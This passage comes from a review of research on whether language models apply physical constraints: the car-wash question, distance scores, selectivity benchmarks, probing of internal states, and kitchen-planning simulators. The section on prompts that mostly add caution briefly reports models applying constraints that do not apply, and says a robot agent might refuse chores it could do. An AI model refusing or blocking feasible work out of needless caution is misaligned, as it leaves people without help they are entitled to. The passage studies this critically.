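$d_{HM}$ is the typical distance between the model's answers and people's. $LB$, the lower bound, is how far one person's answer lies from the average of the other people's answers about the same photograph. $UB$, the upper bound, is the 95th percentile of the distances between people's answers about one photograph and the average answer about another. If $LB$ is 0.30, $UB$ is 0.80 and the model's distance is 0.45, the score is (0.45 − 0.30)/(0.80 − 0.30), or 0.3. A score of 0 means the model's answer is as typical as another person's would be, and a score of 1 means it is as far off as an answer about the wrong photograph.

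On this scale, the models' answers differed from people's by about 0.18 more on the affordance tasks than on the other tasks. Better prompts brought the models closer to people on the senses, feelings and predictions, but not on affordances. About 6% of the affordance scores were above 1, compared with 1% for general knowledge. Affordances were not the only weak point, since nearly 9% of the sensory scores were also above 1.

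Rosenberg and colleagues also report that newer models did no better than older ones on affordance tasks. However, their estimate pointed towards improvement, with a margin of error that just included zero, so the data fit either slow progress or none. The differences between model families were also larger than the gap between tasks. For example, two small DeepSeek models scored 0.44 worse than the Claude models.

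A more serious problem is that the measure compares models with people rather than with the physical world. Suppose a photograph shows a bench and a low wall, and people mention only the bench. A model that also mentions the wall moves away from the human average, although the wall would make a good seat. If everyone overlooks that the bench is broken, a model that also overlooks it scores well. Some of these questions have checkable answers, because directions for a blind person either lead through the room or into a table. Rosenberg and colleagues did not check them, so their results cannot show how often the models' advice would fail.

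Style could also affect the scores, since the models' answers averaged 56 words and people's averaged 14. But the models were no wordier on affordance tasks than on the others, so length does not explain why scores were lowest on those tasks.

### Six explanations for the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues tested six explanations for the gap, and found no support for three that concern the prompts and the wording of the answers:

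- *Long prompts.* Some of the models can process only a limited amount of text, so a long prompt leaves less room for the answer. The affordance prompts were no longer than the others.
- *Uncertainty.* Models used hedging words such as "maybe" more often than people did, but not more often in affordance answers than elsewhere.
- *Stock answers.* A score below 0 means that a model's answers are more typical than an individual person's, which suggests generic writing. Only 13.8% of affordance scores were negative, compared with 54.7% for predictions.

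Another possibility was that the models reason well enough but fail to extract the layout of the room from a photograph. To test this, one of the researchers wrote a description of each scene that included distances and positions. The one for a church, for example, put the altar about 25 metres ahead, up two shallow stairs. Six models answered the sitting and walking questions from the descriptions alone. The average distance between their answers and people's rose from 0.16 with the photographs to 0.22 with the text. Walking directions stayed about the same, and answers about sitting got worse.

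The researchers gave the same descriptions to 800 new participants, whose answers differed by only 0.11 from those of people who had seen the photographs. For sitting, the difference was 0.04, so the text gave people nearly everything they needed. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the situation of a text-only agent, and it suggests that the models made less use of a good description than people did.

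The same test also shows why its scale needs cautious interpretation. On walking directions, the people who had read the descriptions scored 0.18, which is further from the original answers than the models' average of 0.16 with photographs, even though those people understand walking. A difference in emphasis or a detail missing from the description can produce a score of this size.

The models may not represent anyone standing in the scene. Rosenberg and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt saying that the reader was standing where the camera was and facing into the scene. This brought the models' answers closer to people's, much more for sitting than for walking directions. They conclude that models are poor at placing a human-like body in a three-dimensional space. But the added sentence also removes an ambiguity, because "on the left" is unclear unless the reader knows which way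 the speaker is facing.

The last explanation was that the training text contains too little about affordances. Rosenberg and colleagues compared two collections of about 12 million image captions each with instructions from the website WikiHow. Words related to affordances were only slightly less common in the captions than words about feelings. The grammar differed much more. Captions almost never address the reader as "you", whereas WikiHow's instructions nearly always do, a difference of more than 90 percentage points. Phrases such as "path through the forest" were more common in captions, but they describe a place without telling anyone to walk there.

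Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that sparse captions account for the whole gap, and captions are only part of what models train on. A model trained on websites like WikiHow has processed many sentences that tell "you" what to do. But these instructions have gaps too, because their writers also leave out what any reader with a body would know, such as turning an overturned chair upright before sitting on it.

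## Physical constraints that models know but do not apply

In February 2026 a one-line question spread across social media. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash, but all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. Gaps in the training text are an unlikely explanation, because people have written plenty about taking cars to be washed. Researchers have used this question and others like it to test whether a model that has learned a physical fact can still recommend an action that ignores it.

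### The car-wash question

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich required each model to choose "drive" or "walk" for a trip to a car wash and give a reason. On a single run, 11 models chose driving. Over ten more runs each, five chose driving every time, 15 sometimes and 33 never.

The models' reasons were sometimes odder than their answers. Perplexity's Sonar first chose driving because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. It repeated this argument in all ten later runs but chose walking each time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still chose walking.

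The company Rapidata gave the same two options to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose driving. Seven of the 53 models did better, and GPT-5, with seven correct answers out of ten, did about as well. The rest of the people chose walking, which suggests that they either answered carelessly or understood the question differently. Someone could take it to mean that the car is already at the car wash, or that they are only going to ask about prices. According to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, some people on social media blamed the testers for leaving out information.

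An experiment in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) bears on this objection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the bare question (with a distance of 100 metres) 20 times and recommended walking every time. It chose driving in 30% of runs when the prompt also gave the car's model, location and parking status, and in 85% when the prompt instead made it write out the situation and the task before answering. If doubt about where the car was had caused most of the errors, adding those details about the car should have helped much more than it did. Ambiguity probably explains some of the wrong answers, but 20 runs per condition on one question are too few to show how many.

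Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, says that the car wash question no longer works as a test because models have learned the answer from Reddit. That seems only partly true. Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car* reports a later poll of 35 models, in which 22 chose walking and 12 chose driving. GPT-5.5 chose driving in one Opper poll and walking in another. Even a model that answers correctly may have memorised the answer, so researchers need many questions of the same kind.

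### How distance sets the answer

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, first examined how the answer changes with distance. They used seven open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, because these let researchers read off the exact probability of each answer. Their score for a question at distance $d$ is

$s(d) = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$

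A score of 0 means "walk" and "drive" are equally likely answers. A score of +2.2 means "walk" is about nine times as likely as "drive", and a negative score means "drive" is more likely. When the car wash was 100 metres away, "walk" was the more likely answer for six of the seven models in all six wordings of the question.

The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison they asked the same models about going out for coffee, where walking is sensible if the shop is near and driving is sensible if it is far. A model that applied the requirement properly should prefer driving to the car wash at every distance. Instead, the preference for walking faded with distance in both cases, and the car-wash curve was roughly the coffee curve moved down by a constant amount $\delta$:

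$s_{\text{wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$

The average shift ranged from −2.0 to −10.1, depending on the model. The need to bring the car therefore did count towards driving, but at short distances the pull of a nearby destination outweighed it. Four of the models show the pattern:

| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Drives for coffee from | Drives to car wash from |
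|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

Qwen3-32B recommends walking to a car wash 1 km away, which would leave the car at home. At 2 km it recommends driving, but that distance is a fair reason to drive even without a car to wash.

GPT-OSS-120B answers correctly at every distance. Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that it does so for the wrong reason. It only weakly prefers walking even when coffee is 10 metres away, so a small shift is enough to tip it towards driving. They also point out that its score still falls with distance. This is weak evidence, because a model that understood the requirement perfectly might also become surer of driving as the distance grew, since a longer distance is another reason to drive.

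The experiment has two limitations. The researchers read the probabilities before the model had written anything, so the scores show its immediate preference and not what it would conclude after reasoning. One of their two follow-up scenarios, about driving 80 metres to a tyre shop with a flat tyre, is a poor test because driving on a flat tyre is a bad idea, and the researchers' own benchmark gives it as an example of a violated precondition.

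### Which requirements models miss

That benchmark, the *Heuristic Override Benchmark* (HOB), has 500 prompts and covers many more situations. Each scenario combines a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, with an unstated requirement of one of five types. Li, Zhang and colleagues ran 14 models on it, ten times per prompt, and had another language model grade the answers. On the 142 basic questions in which the requirement applied, the models averaged 84.2%:

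| Type of requirement | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedure | The shop must still be open | 81.7% |
| Scope | A petrol station may not repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | A flat tyre rules out driving | 93.3% |

Presence was the hardest type for 12 of the 14 models. GPT-5.4 scored 60.6% on it and Llama 4 Scout 29.4%. GPT-OSS-120B, which always chose to drive to the car wash, scored 31.7% on presence and had the lowest overall score. These low scores are much better evidence than the shape of its curve that it was not reasoning about the car. They also show that one famous question can establish very little.

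Part of the gap between presence and the other types may come from the misleading cues in the questions. The presence questions use only nearness or speed as cues, and nearness misled models most. Accuracy also rose from 70.0% to 84.3% when the researchers weakened the cue, for example by moving the car wash from 50 metres to two miles away. Some of that rise may not reflect better reasoning, because at two miles the distance alone is enough reason to recommend driving.

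Tang (2026) found a similar weakness with different questions. *BrainBench* has 100 brainteasers in 20 categories, one of which covers objects that have to travel with their owner. In one question, a boat needs repairs at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the owner asks whether to walk or sail. Eight Claude and GPT models averaged 40% in this category, which tied for the lowest of the 20. However, the category has only five questions, and Tang had no formal human baseline. Tang also reports ten runs per question, but the total of 300 answers per model implies three.

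Chris Hay of IBM attributes the car-wash failures mainly to small models and to models run without "thinking" mode. Tang's results give this limited support. Thinking mode raised overall accuracy by about three points for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but lowered it in some categories.

### Paired questions and selectivity

A model can answer the car-wash question correctly because it has worked out that the car must be there, or because it recommends driving whenever someone asks whether to walk or drive. To tell these apart, Li, Zhang and colleagues ask a second question in which the car is not needed. For example, someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk.

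HOB included rewritten questions of this kind, but the rewrites changed too much. In an audit of 100 pairs, the two versions differed in length by about ten words on average, and only four pairs were worded similarly enough to meet the researchers' later standard. The researchers therefore built *CORE-100*, a set of 100 scenarios in which a tiny edit removes the requirement. One edit replaces "couch" with "lamp", because a lamp is light enough to carry. Five people judged every version of each candidate scenario, and the researchers kept a scenario only if at least four agreed on the better action and the edit reversed that action.

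This process rejected HOB's own car-wash scenario, even after a rewrite. The paper does not record which version led to the rejection, so people may have disagreed about the washing question or only about one of its variants. Either way, the rejection somewhat supports the complaint that the original is unclear. Similar scenarios passed, including one about having new tyres put on a car across the street.

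Let $p_A$ be the probability that a model chooses the action the requirement calls for when the requirement applies, and $p_R$ the probability that it chooses the same action when the requirement is absent. The researchers define *selectivity* as the difference:

$S = p_A - p_R$

Claude Opus 4.6 had $p_A = 1.00$ and $p_R = 0.18$, so its selectivity was 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. GPT-5.4 had $p_A = 0.92$ and $p_R = 0.31$, so its selectivity was 0.61. A model that always recommended driving, or always took the equivalent cautious action, would score perfectly on the questions where the requirement applied but have a selectivity of 0.

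| | Requirement applies ($p_A$) | Requirement absent ($p_R$) | Selectivity ($S$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the cautious action | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| People | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

On questions with a hidden requirement, Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first with 100% accuracy. Its accuracy falls to about 91% when averaged over the versions with and without the requirement, which puts it fourth, behind DeepSeek R1 and two others. GPT-5.4 drops from 92% to about 80%. All ten models tested on CORE-100 applied absent requirements more often than they missed real ones, so testing only questions with a hidden requirement would overstate every model's accuracy. The human score is also somewhat too high, because the same judgments were also used to choose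 the scenarios.

Most of the requirements the models missed were again presence requirements. In those 16 scenarios, the models took the right action 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for each of the other types. GPT-5.4 did so only 47% of the time, and on the question about new tyres, models recommended driving 46% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on the presence scenarios, so even some models that companies have since replaced did not show this failure.

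Selectivity weights the two kinds of mistake equally, though one is often worse than the other. Driving 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, whereas walking to have the car washed defeats the purpose of the trip. Over-application would be more serious in an agent that controls a robot, because the agent might refuse chores it could do.

Stating the requirement helped the models that tended to miss it. Adding a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy on the constrained questions from 80% to 97%, while an irrelevant clause about the couch's cover made no difference. A fuller scene description may help for the same reason. But models can fail to use a requirement even when it is stated. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes 500 everyday two-option questions whose deciding constraint is in the prompt. Gemini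 still got 3.6% of them wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek's chat model 36.4%.

### Noticing a problem and carrying on

Claude Sonnet 4.5's remark about the automatic wash was not an isolated case. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that cannot work and added numbers that could prompt a model to calculate an answer. Some involve carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. A correct answer points out the problem and does not then give a plan that ignores it.

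Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, with 54.8%, and eight models scored below 30%. Models did worse on requests that contained more numbers. Wu and colleagues kept requests that a strong model had already failed, so these rates are not estimates of how often models fail in everyday use.

In some failures the model never mentioned the problem, while in others it mentioned the problem and produced the plan anyway. GLM-5.1 mentioned the problem and still produced the plan on 44% of all requests, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 13%. Wu and colleagues took these cases from four models and asked about the same physical fact again without the surrounding task. Each model answered more than 90% of these questions correctly.

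This is good evidence that a model can know the relevant fact and not act on it, but it covers only cases in which the model had already mentioned the problem. The researchers did not repeat the test on answers that missed the problem completely, which made up 29% to 60% of the total, depending on the model. Some of those failures could come from a lack of knowledge.

### Evidence from inside the models

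Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, looked for the missing requirement in the models' internal states. They used probes, which are small programs trained to read a particular fact from the numbers that a language model's layers compute as they process text. The probes distinguished prompts with the requirement from versions without it with 94.5% accuracy for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B.

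These figures show less than the paper's title suggests. The 100 scenarios have the same name as the validated set, CORE100, but the data date from May 2026, and the researchers did not freeze the validated pairs until July. The earlier scenarios came from HOB, whose paired versions often differed in many words, so a probe could have separated them by wording alone. Even with perfectly matched pairs, a probe that can tell "get my car washed" from "pick up a gift card" shows only that the model's state reflects the words it has read, not that the model has worked out where the car needs to be.

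The second experiment used *activation patching*, which copies part of the internal state from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes. The procedure had three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt that states the requirement, and save the state of one layer at the last word.
2. Run the model on the ordinary prompt, which leaves the requirement unstated, and overwrite the same part of its state with the saved one.
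3. Measure how far the model now prefers the correct answer over the tempting one.

In Qwen3-14B, the advantage of the correct answer, on the same logarithmic scale as the distance scores, rose from 1.40 to 7.78, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 590. In GPT-OSS-20B, the advantage barely changed, falling from 0.49 to 0.42.

The researchers also copied the saved state into prompts where the requirement was absent. If the state only pushed Qwen3-14B towards the cautious answer in general, the model should have started getting these questions wrong. Its preference for the correct answer fell from 1.66 to 0.82 but did not reverse, so the later layers seem to have combined the copied information with the rest of the question.

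This is reasonable evidence that Qwen3-14B can use the requirement once the information is in its state. But the saved state came from a prompt that stated the requirement explicitly, so the experiment does not show that the model had inferred it in the ordinary run. The GPT-OSS-20B result is harder to interpret. Either its later layers do not use the information, as the researchers believe, or copying the state of one layer at one word was not enough to pass it on.

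### Prompts that mostly add caution

If models have the relevant facts, a prompt that makes them think about requirements should help. Jo's increase from 0% to 85% does not establish this, because every run asked the same question and the correct answer was to drive. A prompt that made the model recommend driving more often in general would have scored just as well. A result from Wu and colleagues has the same problem. Telling models to check feasibility first made them object to more requests, but all the requests were impossible.

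An earlier version of *The Model Says Walk* reported that asking models to list the necessary conditions before answering was a "zero-cost" fix that added six to nine points on weaker models. The current version withdraws that conclusion. With this prompt, the share of questions Llama 4 Scout got right on all ten attempts rose from 28.4% to 58.2% when the requirement was absent, but fell from 66.9% to 57.0% when the requirement applied, which was the case the prompt was supposed to fix. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds of question in HOB, but on the validated pairs the prompt barely changed its accuracy when the requirement applied and made it apply absent requirements five points more often.

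Li, Zhang and colleagues tried three such prompts on four models using the validated pairs. Asking DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps raised selectivity by 0.04, the only statistically reliable gain among the 12 combinations. A fourth prompt, which asked the model to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable, made DeepSeek R1 apply absent requirements 31 points more often.

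Li, Krishnan and Padman report much worse results. Across ten models and four prompts, accuracy rose by only one to four points on average when the requirement applied, and fell by more than 40 points when it was absent. They argue that each prompt gets the model to mention the requirement whether or not it matters, which then leads it to the cautious answer. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is probably wrong, since the same three ordinary prompts never raised over-application by more than five points on the validated pairs.

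The grading may account for much of the difference. Both HOB and this study used a language model as the judge, with a prompt from HOB. When Li, Zhang and colleagues tested a judge that had been told about the requirement, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong in cases where the requirement was absent. One table in Li, Krishnan and Padman's study also lists an accuracy of −2% for Claude Opus 4.6, which is impossible.

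A prompt that works alone may stop working inside a longer one. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) repeated Jo's car-wash test on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the prompt contained only the instructions to write out the situation and task first, the model chose driving in all 100 runs. When the same instructions were placed in two longer prompts written for a real product, the model chose driving in none of 20 runs with one and six of 20 with the other. This is a concern for agents that control robots or simulated households, because their prompts must also list skills, rules and the contents of the room.

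## Plans that lose track of the body and of changing objects

The car-wash question calls for one decision, based on facts that don't change while the model answers. A household chore takes dozens of decisions, and each action changes facts that later actions depend on, as in the milk plan. An agent that writes its whole plan in advance has to work out what it will be holding, what will be open and what will be dirty after every step. Researchers call this *state tracking*.

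### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step of a plan right with probability $p$, and a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that a plan of $n$ steps contains no mistake is then

$P = p^n$

The recipes in SIMMER, the cooking benchmark that Lu and colleagues built, take 26.6 actions on average. For a plan of 26 steps, the formula gives:

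| Errors per step | Chance of an error-free plan |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 88% |
| 1% | 77% |
| 2% | 59% |
| 5% | 26% |
| 7% | 15% |

A model that gets 95% of steps right would make at least one error in about three plans in four. Cutting its error rate from 5% to 1% would nearly triple the share of error-free plans. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes the same point about long tasks in general. It also found that a model's accuracy per step is not constant and that models sometimes correct their own mistakes, so this calculation is only a rough guide. *LEAD* (2026) describes accuracy on long puzzles falling quickly with length even when every step is simple.

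### Missing steps

The Embodied Agent Interface, which Li and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt to find out where such plans go wrong. They gave 18 language models the starting state of a simulated home, the goal and the rules, and asked for a complete list of actions. The tasks came from VirtualHome, where a solution takes about nine steps, and from BEHAVIOR, where it takes about 15. The table shows the percentage of BEHAVIOR plans that ran to the end, and the percentage with each type of error:

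| Model | Ran to the end | Missing step | Wrong order | Extra step | Unsuitable object | Hallucinated object or action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 42 | 38 | 15 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 36 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69 | 25 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| o1-preview | 91 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The models rarely chose an object that could never serve the purpose. Mostly they left out a step that the next one required, such as opening a box before taking something out of it or standing up before walking away from a chair. The reverse error is adding an unnecessary step, such as opening a box that is already open.

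Plan length explains only part of the failure rate. GPT-4o's plans ran to the end in 81% of VirtualHome tasks, which implies an error rate of about 2.3% per step. At that rate, about 71% of its BEHAVIOR plans should have run to the end, but only 53% did, so the steps in BEHAVIOR must also be harder. The reasoning model o1-preview did better on the longer BEHAVIOR plans than on VirtualHome (73%), where it more often used objects or actions that did not exist.

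Li and colleagues also asked the models to write the preconditions and effects of each action. In VirtualHome, the models did worst on relations such as holding, for example that a person must be holding a toothbrush before brushing their teeth.

### The SIMMER kitchen

The Embodied Agent Interface checks whether a plan runs and whether it reaches the goal. A plan can pass both checks and still give someone food poisoning, so Lu and colleagues built a simulated kitchen that also records harm. They collected recipes from wikiHow and Instructables, had GPT-5.4 extract the actions and objects and draft formal definitions, and corrected the drafts by hand. The kitchen has 77 actions and 262 objects, which allow about 46,800 plausible combinations. Counted the same way, VirtualHome has 18 actions and at most 23,009 combinations.

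The test consists of 100 recipes covering 12 cooking techniques. The prompt gives the model the goal, every object with its location and state, and the definition of every action. The model writes the entire plan without feedback, and the executor then processes it line by line:

1. It checks that the action and the objects exist. If they do not, it records an immediate failure and skips the step.
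2. It checks each precondition against the current state and records every unmet one as an immediate failure.
3. It applies the action's effects, whether or not the preconditions held, and updates the state of every object involved, including any contamination.
4. After the last step, it looks for latent failures, such as contaminated or uncooked food and appliances that are still on.

The executor continues after an unmet precondition, so it can check the whole plan, whereas a robot would have stopped. But the number of failures per plan can exceed the number of mistakes, because one careless action can break two preconditions.

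The table shows the results for six models. The middle columns give the percentage of plans with at least one failure of each type, and irreversible failures are the latent ones that no later action can undo:

| Model | Error-free plans | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible | Failures per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 66% | 32% | 20% | 2.47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 74% | 56% | 24% | 2.86 |
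| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11% | 85% | 29% | 28% | 3.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1% | 96% | 48% | 36% | 6.54 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1% | 99% | 46% | 34% | 6.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 99% | 52% | 45% | 6.53 |

By the formula, a 17% rate of error-free plans over 26 steps corresponds to an error rate of about 6.6% per step. But the failures are not independent. If Gemini 3 Flash's 2.47 failures per plan had been spread randomly across the recipes, only about 8% of its plans would have been error-free. Some recipes must therefore have several failures, either because they are harder or because one mistake leads to another.

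The models' ranking also depends on which failures matter most. Claude Opus 4.6 had the fewest plans with a latent failure and GPT-5.4 had the most, but nearly all of those plans from Claude Opus 4.6 contained an irreversible failure, compared with fewer than half of those from GPT-5.4.

In March 2026, Lu and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 at its low reasoning setting and Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking, so these results are for models that were doing little reasoning. Companies have released stronger models since.

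### Failures that stop a plan and failures that do not

Lu and colleagues sorted the immediate failures into four groups, which correspond closely to the kinds of error in the milk plan. The most common failures broke the limits of the body, as when the agent tries to grab an egg while holding a bowl, or to slice a lemon without first picking up the knife. Other plans got an object's state wrong, such as pouring from an empty container, or used an unsuitable object, such as chopping a liquid. A small group involved hallucinated objects.

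Lu and colleagues attribute the body errors to a "disembodied understanding of actions". A simpler explanation is that the model lost track of what was in the hand, just as it lost track of whether the fridge was open. Because all six models had a similar mix of failures, they also conclude that the weaknesses are fundamental to language models. But the kitchen's rules could produce the same pattern. Almost every recipe requires many grabs, and each grab requires an empty hand, so any model that makes occasional tracking errors will make many of them there.

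The latent failures fall into three groups. The most common is *state propagation*, in which a property passes unnoticed from one object to another by contact. Take a plan for a chicken salad:

| Step | Preconditions | Cutting board afterwards | Lettuce afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice the raw chicken on the board | met | contaminated | clean |
| Fry the chicken in the pan | met | contaminated | clean |
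| Slice the lettuce on the same board | met | contaminated | contaminated |
| Serve the chicken and lettuce | met | contaminated | contaminated |

Every action in the plan can be carried out, so an executor that checks only preconditions would report success. SIMMER marks the board as contaminated when the raw chicken touches it, then marks the lettuce too. At the end it reports a latent failure because the plan serves the lettuce uncooked. If the plan had cooked the lettuce in a soup, the contamination would have done no harm.

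In the second group, the model leaves out a requirement that recipes rarely mention, such as washing a dirty eggshell before cracking it. The last group is *post-goal neglect*, where the model finishes the dish but leaves the oven on or the fridge open. Two people sorted the latent failures independently and agreed well (a kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They disagreed mainly over whether a failure came from contact or from an unstated requirement, since some involve both.

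### Rules of the simulator and rules of physics

Counting a full hand as a physical error is open to objection, because a cook with a second hand could carry out the same plan. The plan breaks a convention of the simulator rather than a law of nature, and such conventions are somewhat arbitrary. In SIMMER, an agent carrying milk in its only hand can open the fridge, because "open" requires only that the object be openable and closed. ViPlan's rules would not allow this.

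The prompt in SIMMER's appendix states that the agent "can only hold one object at a time", tells the model to track the state carefully, and supplies the preconditions of every action. The models were therefore given the rule but failed to apply it throughout a long plan. That failure would stop a robot with one gripper, but most of these failures would not be a problem for a person reading the plan, so the 66% to 99% of plans with an immediate failure cannot show how often a cook would get stuck.

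Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ET-Plan-Bench*, had GPT-4 move several objects around VirtualHome's homes. It succeeded in 57% of the ordinary tasks and 72% of those where it could use two arms and follow the best route. This comparison does not settle how much the convention matters, because it does not isolate the effect of the second hand. The better route alone could have helped, and the tasks with two arms also took fewer steps (28 against 38 on average).

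Missing steps are also partly a matter of convention, because a person opens the fridge door without being told, but a plan for a simulator must include that step. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025 Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents Challenge*, call this a "human-simulator mismatch". They report on a competition in which teams tried to improve results on the Embodied Agent Interface. Without extra training, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 72% of the BEHAVIOR action-sequencing tasks. The winning team trained a very small model (0.6 billion parameters) on plans checked by the simulator, and it completed 98%. Another team turned errors from earlier attempts into prompt rules such as "If CLOSED: OPEN before interacting". Combined with a method for choosing among several models' answers, this reached 85%.

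If such a small model can learn to plan in BEHAVIOR, the larger models probably lacked practice with the simulator's rules rather than general ability. However, the 98% may overstate the small model's ability, because it may have trained on the same tasks it was tested on. The organisers wrote thousands of new instructions for the final test, but every team's BEHAVIOR success rate is a whole percentage, as it would be if the test had used the 100 public tasks. In VirtualHome, the winning team used a much larger model, and its lead over Gemini was smaller (83% against 68%).

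The objection is much weaker for latent failures, because bacteria spread from a cutting board no matter how many hands the cook has. Some of SIMMER's rules here are still debatable. For example, its eggs start out dirty, though many people never wash an egg before cracking it.

### Objects that are out of sight

SIMMER's prompt lists the contents of every cupboard, which a robot in an unfamiliar home would not know. In *Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents*, Wang and Li (2026) tested state tracking when the agent can see only part of the scene. Their agents received a text description of what was currently visible and chose one action at a time, for up to 100 steps. In one task, the agent puts away cosmetics. Opening the first drawer reveals two missing items but hides the drawer below it. The next description leaves out the lower drawer, so an agent that relies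 on the description alone would forget that it exists.

The 15 models included two successive versions of GPT-5, which got very different results on the tabletop tasks:

| Model | Tasks completed | Actions that could be carried out | Actions that repeated an earlier attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 94% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57% | 89% | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 97% | 12% |

GPT-5.4 rarely attempted something impossible, but nearly half its actions repeated earlier ones, and it ran out of steps in 53% of the tasks. The researchers also changed the scene while the agents worked, for example by moving an object or undoing a finished part of the task. Hiding something behind a new obstacle hurt performance most, lowering the average success rate on tabletop tasks by about ten points.

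Across the scenes, the share of executable actions (on tabletops) and of repeated actions (indoors) predicted success better than the length of the shortest solution did. Repetition may be partly a result of failure, because a stuck agent keeps acting until it reaches the step limit. The test also restricted the memory it was measuring, because each prompt contained only the current description and the agent's last 16 actions. An agent that had looked into a drawer 20 steps earlier had no record of what it found. But GPT-5.5 worked under the same memory restriction and completed more than three times as many tabletop tasks as GPT-5.4, so SIMMER's figures for GPT-5.4 are probably a poor guide to the best models now available.

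### Predicting the state before each step

Lu and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the failures without giving the model any feedback. In *Self-Refine*, which other researchers had developed earlier, the model writes a plan, reviews it against a checklist and writes a corrected version. Lu and colleagues' own prompt, *counterfactual foresight*, makes the model check each step before writing it:

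- what the agent is holding, where it is, and what is open or switched on;
- whether the action's preconditions hold in that state;
- what the action will change, and whether the next action will still be possible;
- whether the action creates a hazard, such as using one board for raw meat and vegetables.

If a check fails, the model revises the step, and at the end it checks that everything is in a safe state. The table gives the percentage of error-free plans:

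| Model | Ordinary prompt | Self-Refine | Counterfactual foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 35 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 44 | 52 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 | 27 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 2 | 26 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 1 | 0 |

By the formula, the foresight prompt reduced GPT-5.4's errors per step from about 7.5% to 2.3%. In one plan made with the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.4 cooked bacon, picked up bread without washing its hands and left the stove on. With the foresight prompt, it dealt with the bread and cheese before touching the raw bacon, and switched off the stove before serving.

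The jump from 13% to 54% cannot be attributed to the prompt alone. According to the appendix, GPT-5.4 ran at high reasoning effort with the foresight prompt and at low effort without it, and Claude Opus 4.6 used extended thinking only in the foresight runs. DeepSeek V3.2 had the same settings in both conditions and still rose from 1% to 26%, which is better evidence that the prompt itself helps. The prompt had a smaller effect on the other models. Gemini 3 Flash had fewer failures per plan, but the share of its plans with at least one immediate failure rose from 66% to 75%.

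To see which part of the prompt did the work, Lu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with only some of the checks. The table gives failures per plan:

| Prompt | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.75 | 1.11 | 0.55 |
| State checks only | 0.69 | 1.13 | 0.48 |
| Hazard checks only | 1.57 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| All checks | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Each set of checks mainly reduced the failures it targeted. More reasoning alone would be unlikely to produce that pattern, so the content of the checks probably matters. Keeping track of hands and doors also does not prevent contamination, even though both depend on following the state of objects. For example, a model can correctly write "the board is on the counter and the hand is empty" without mentioning the raw chicken juice on the board.

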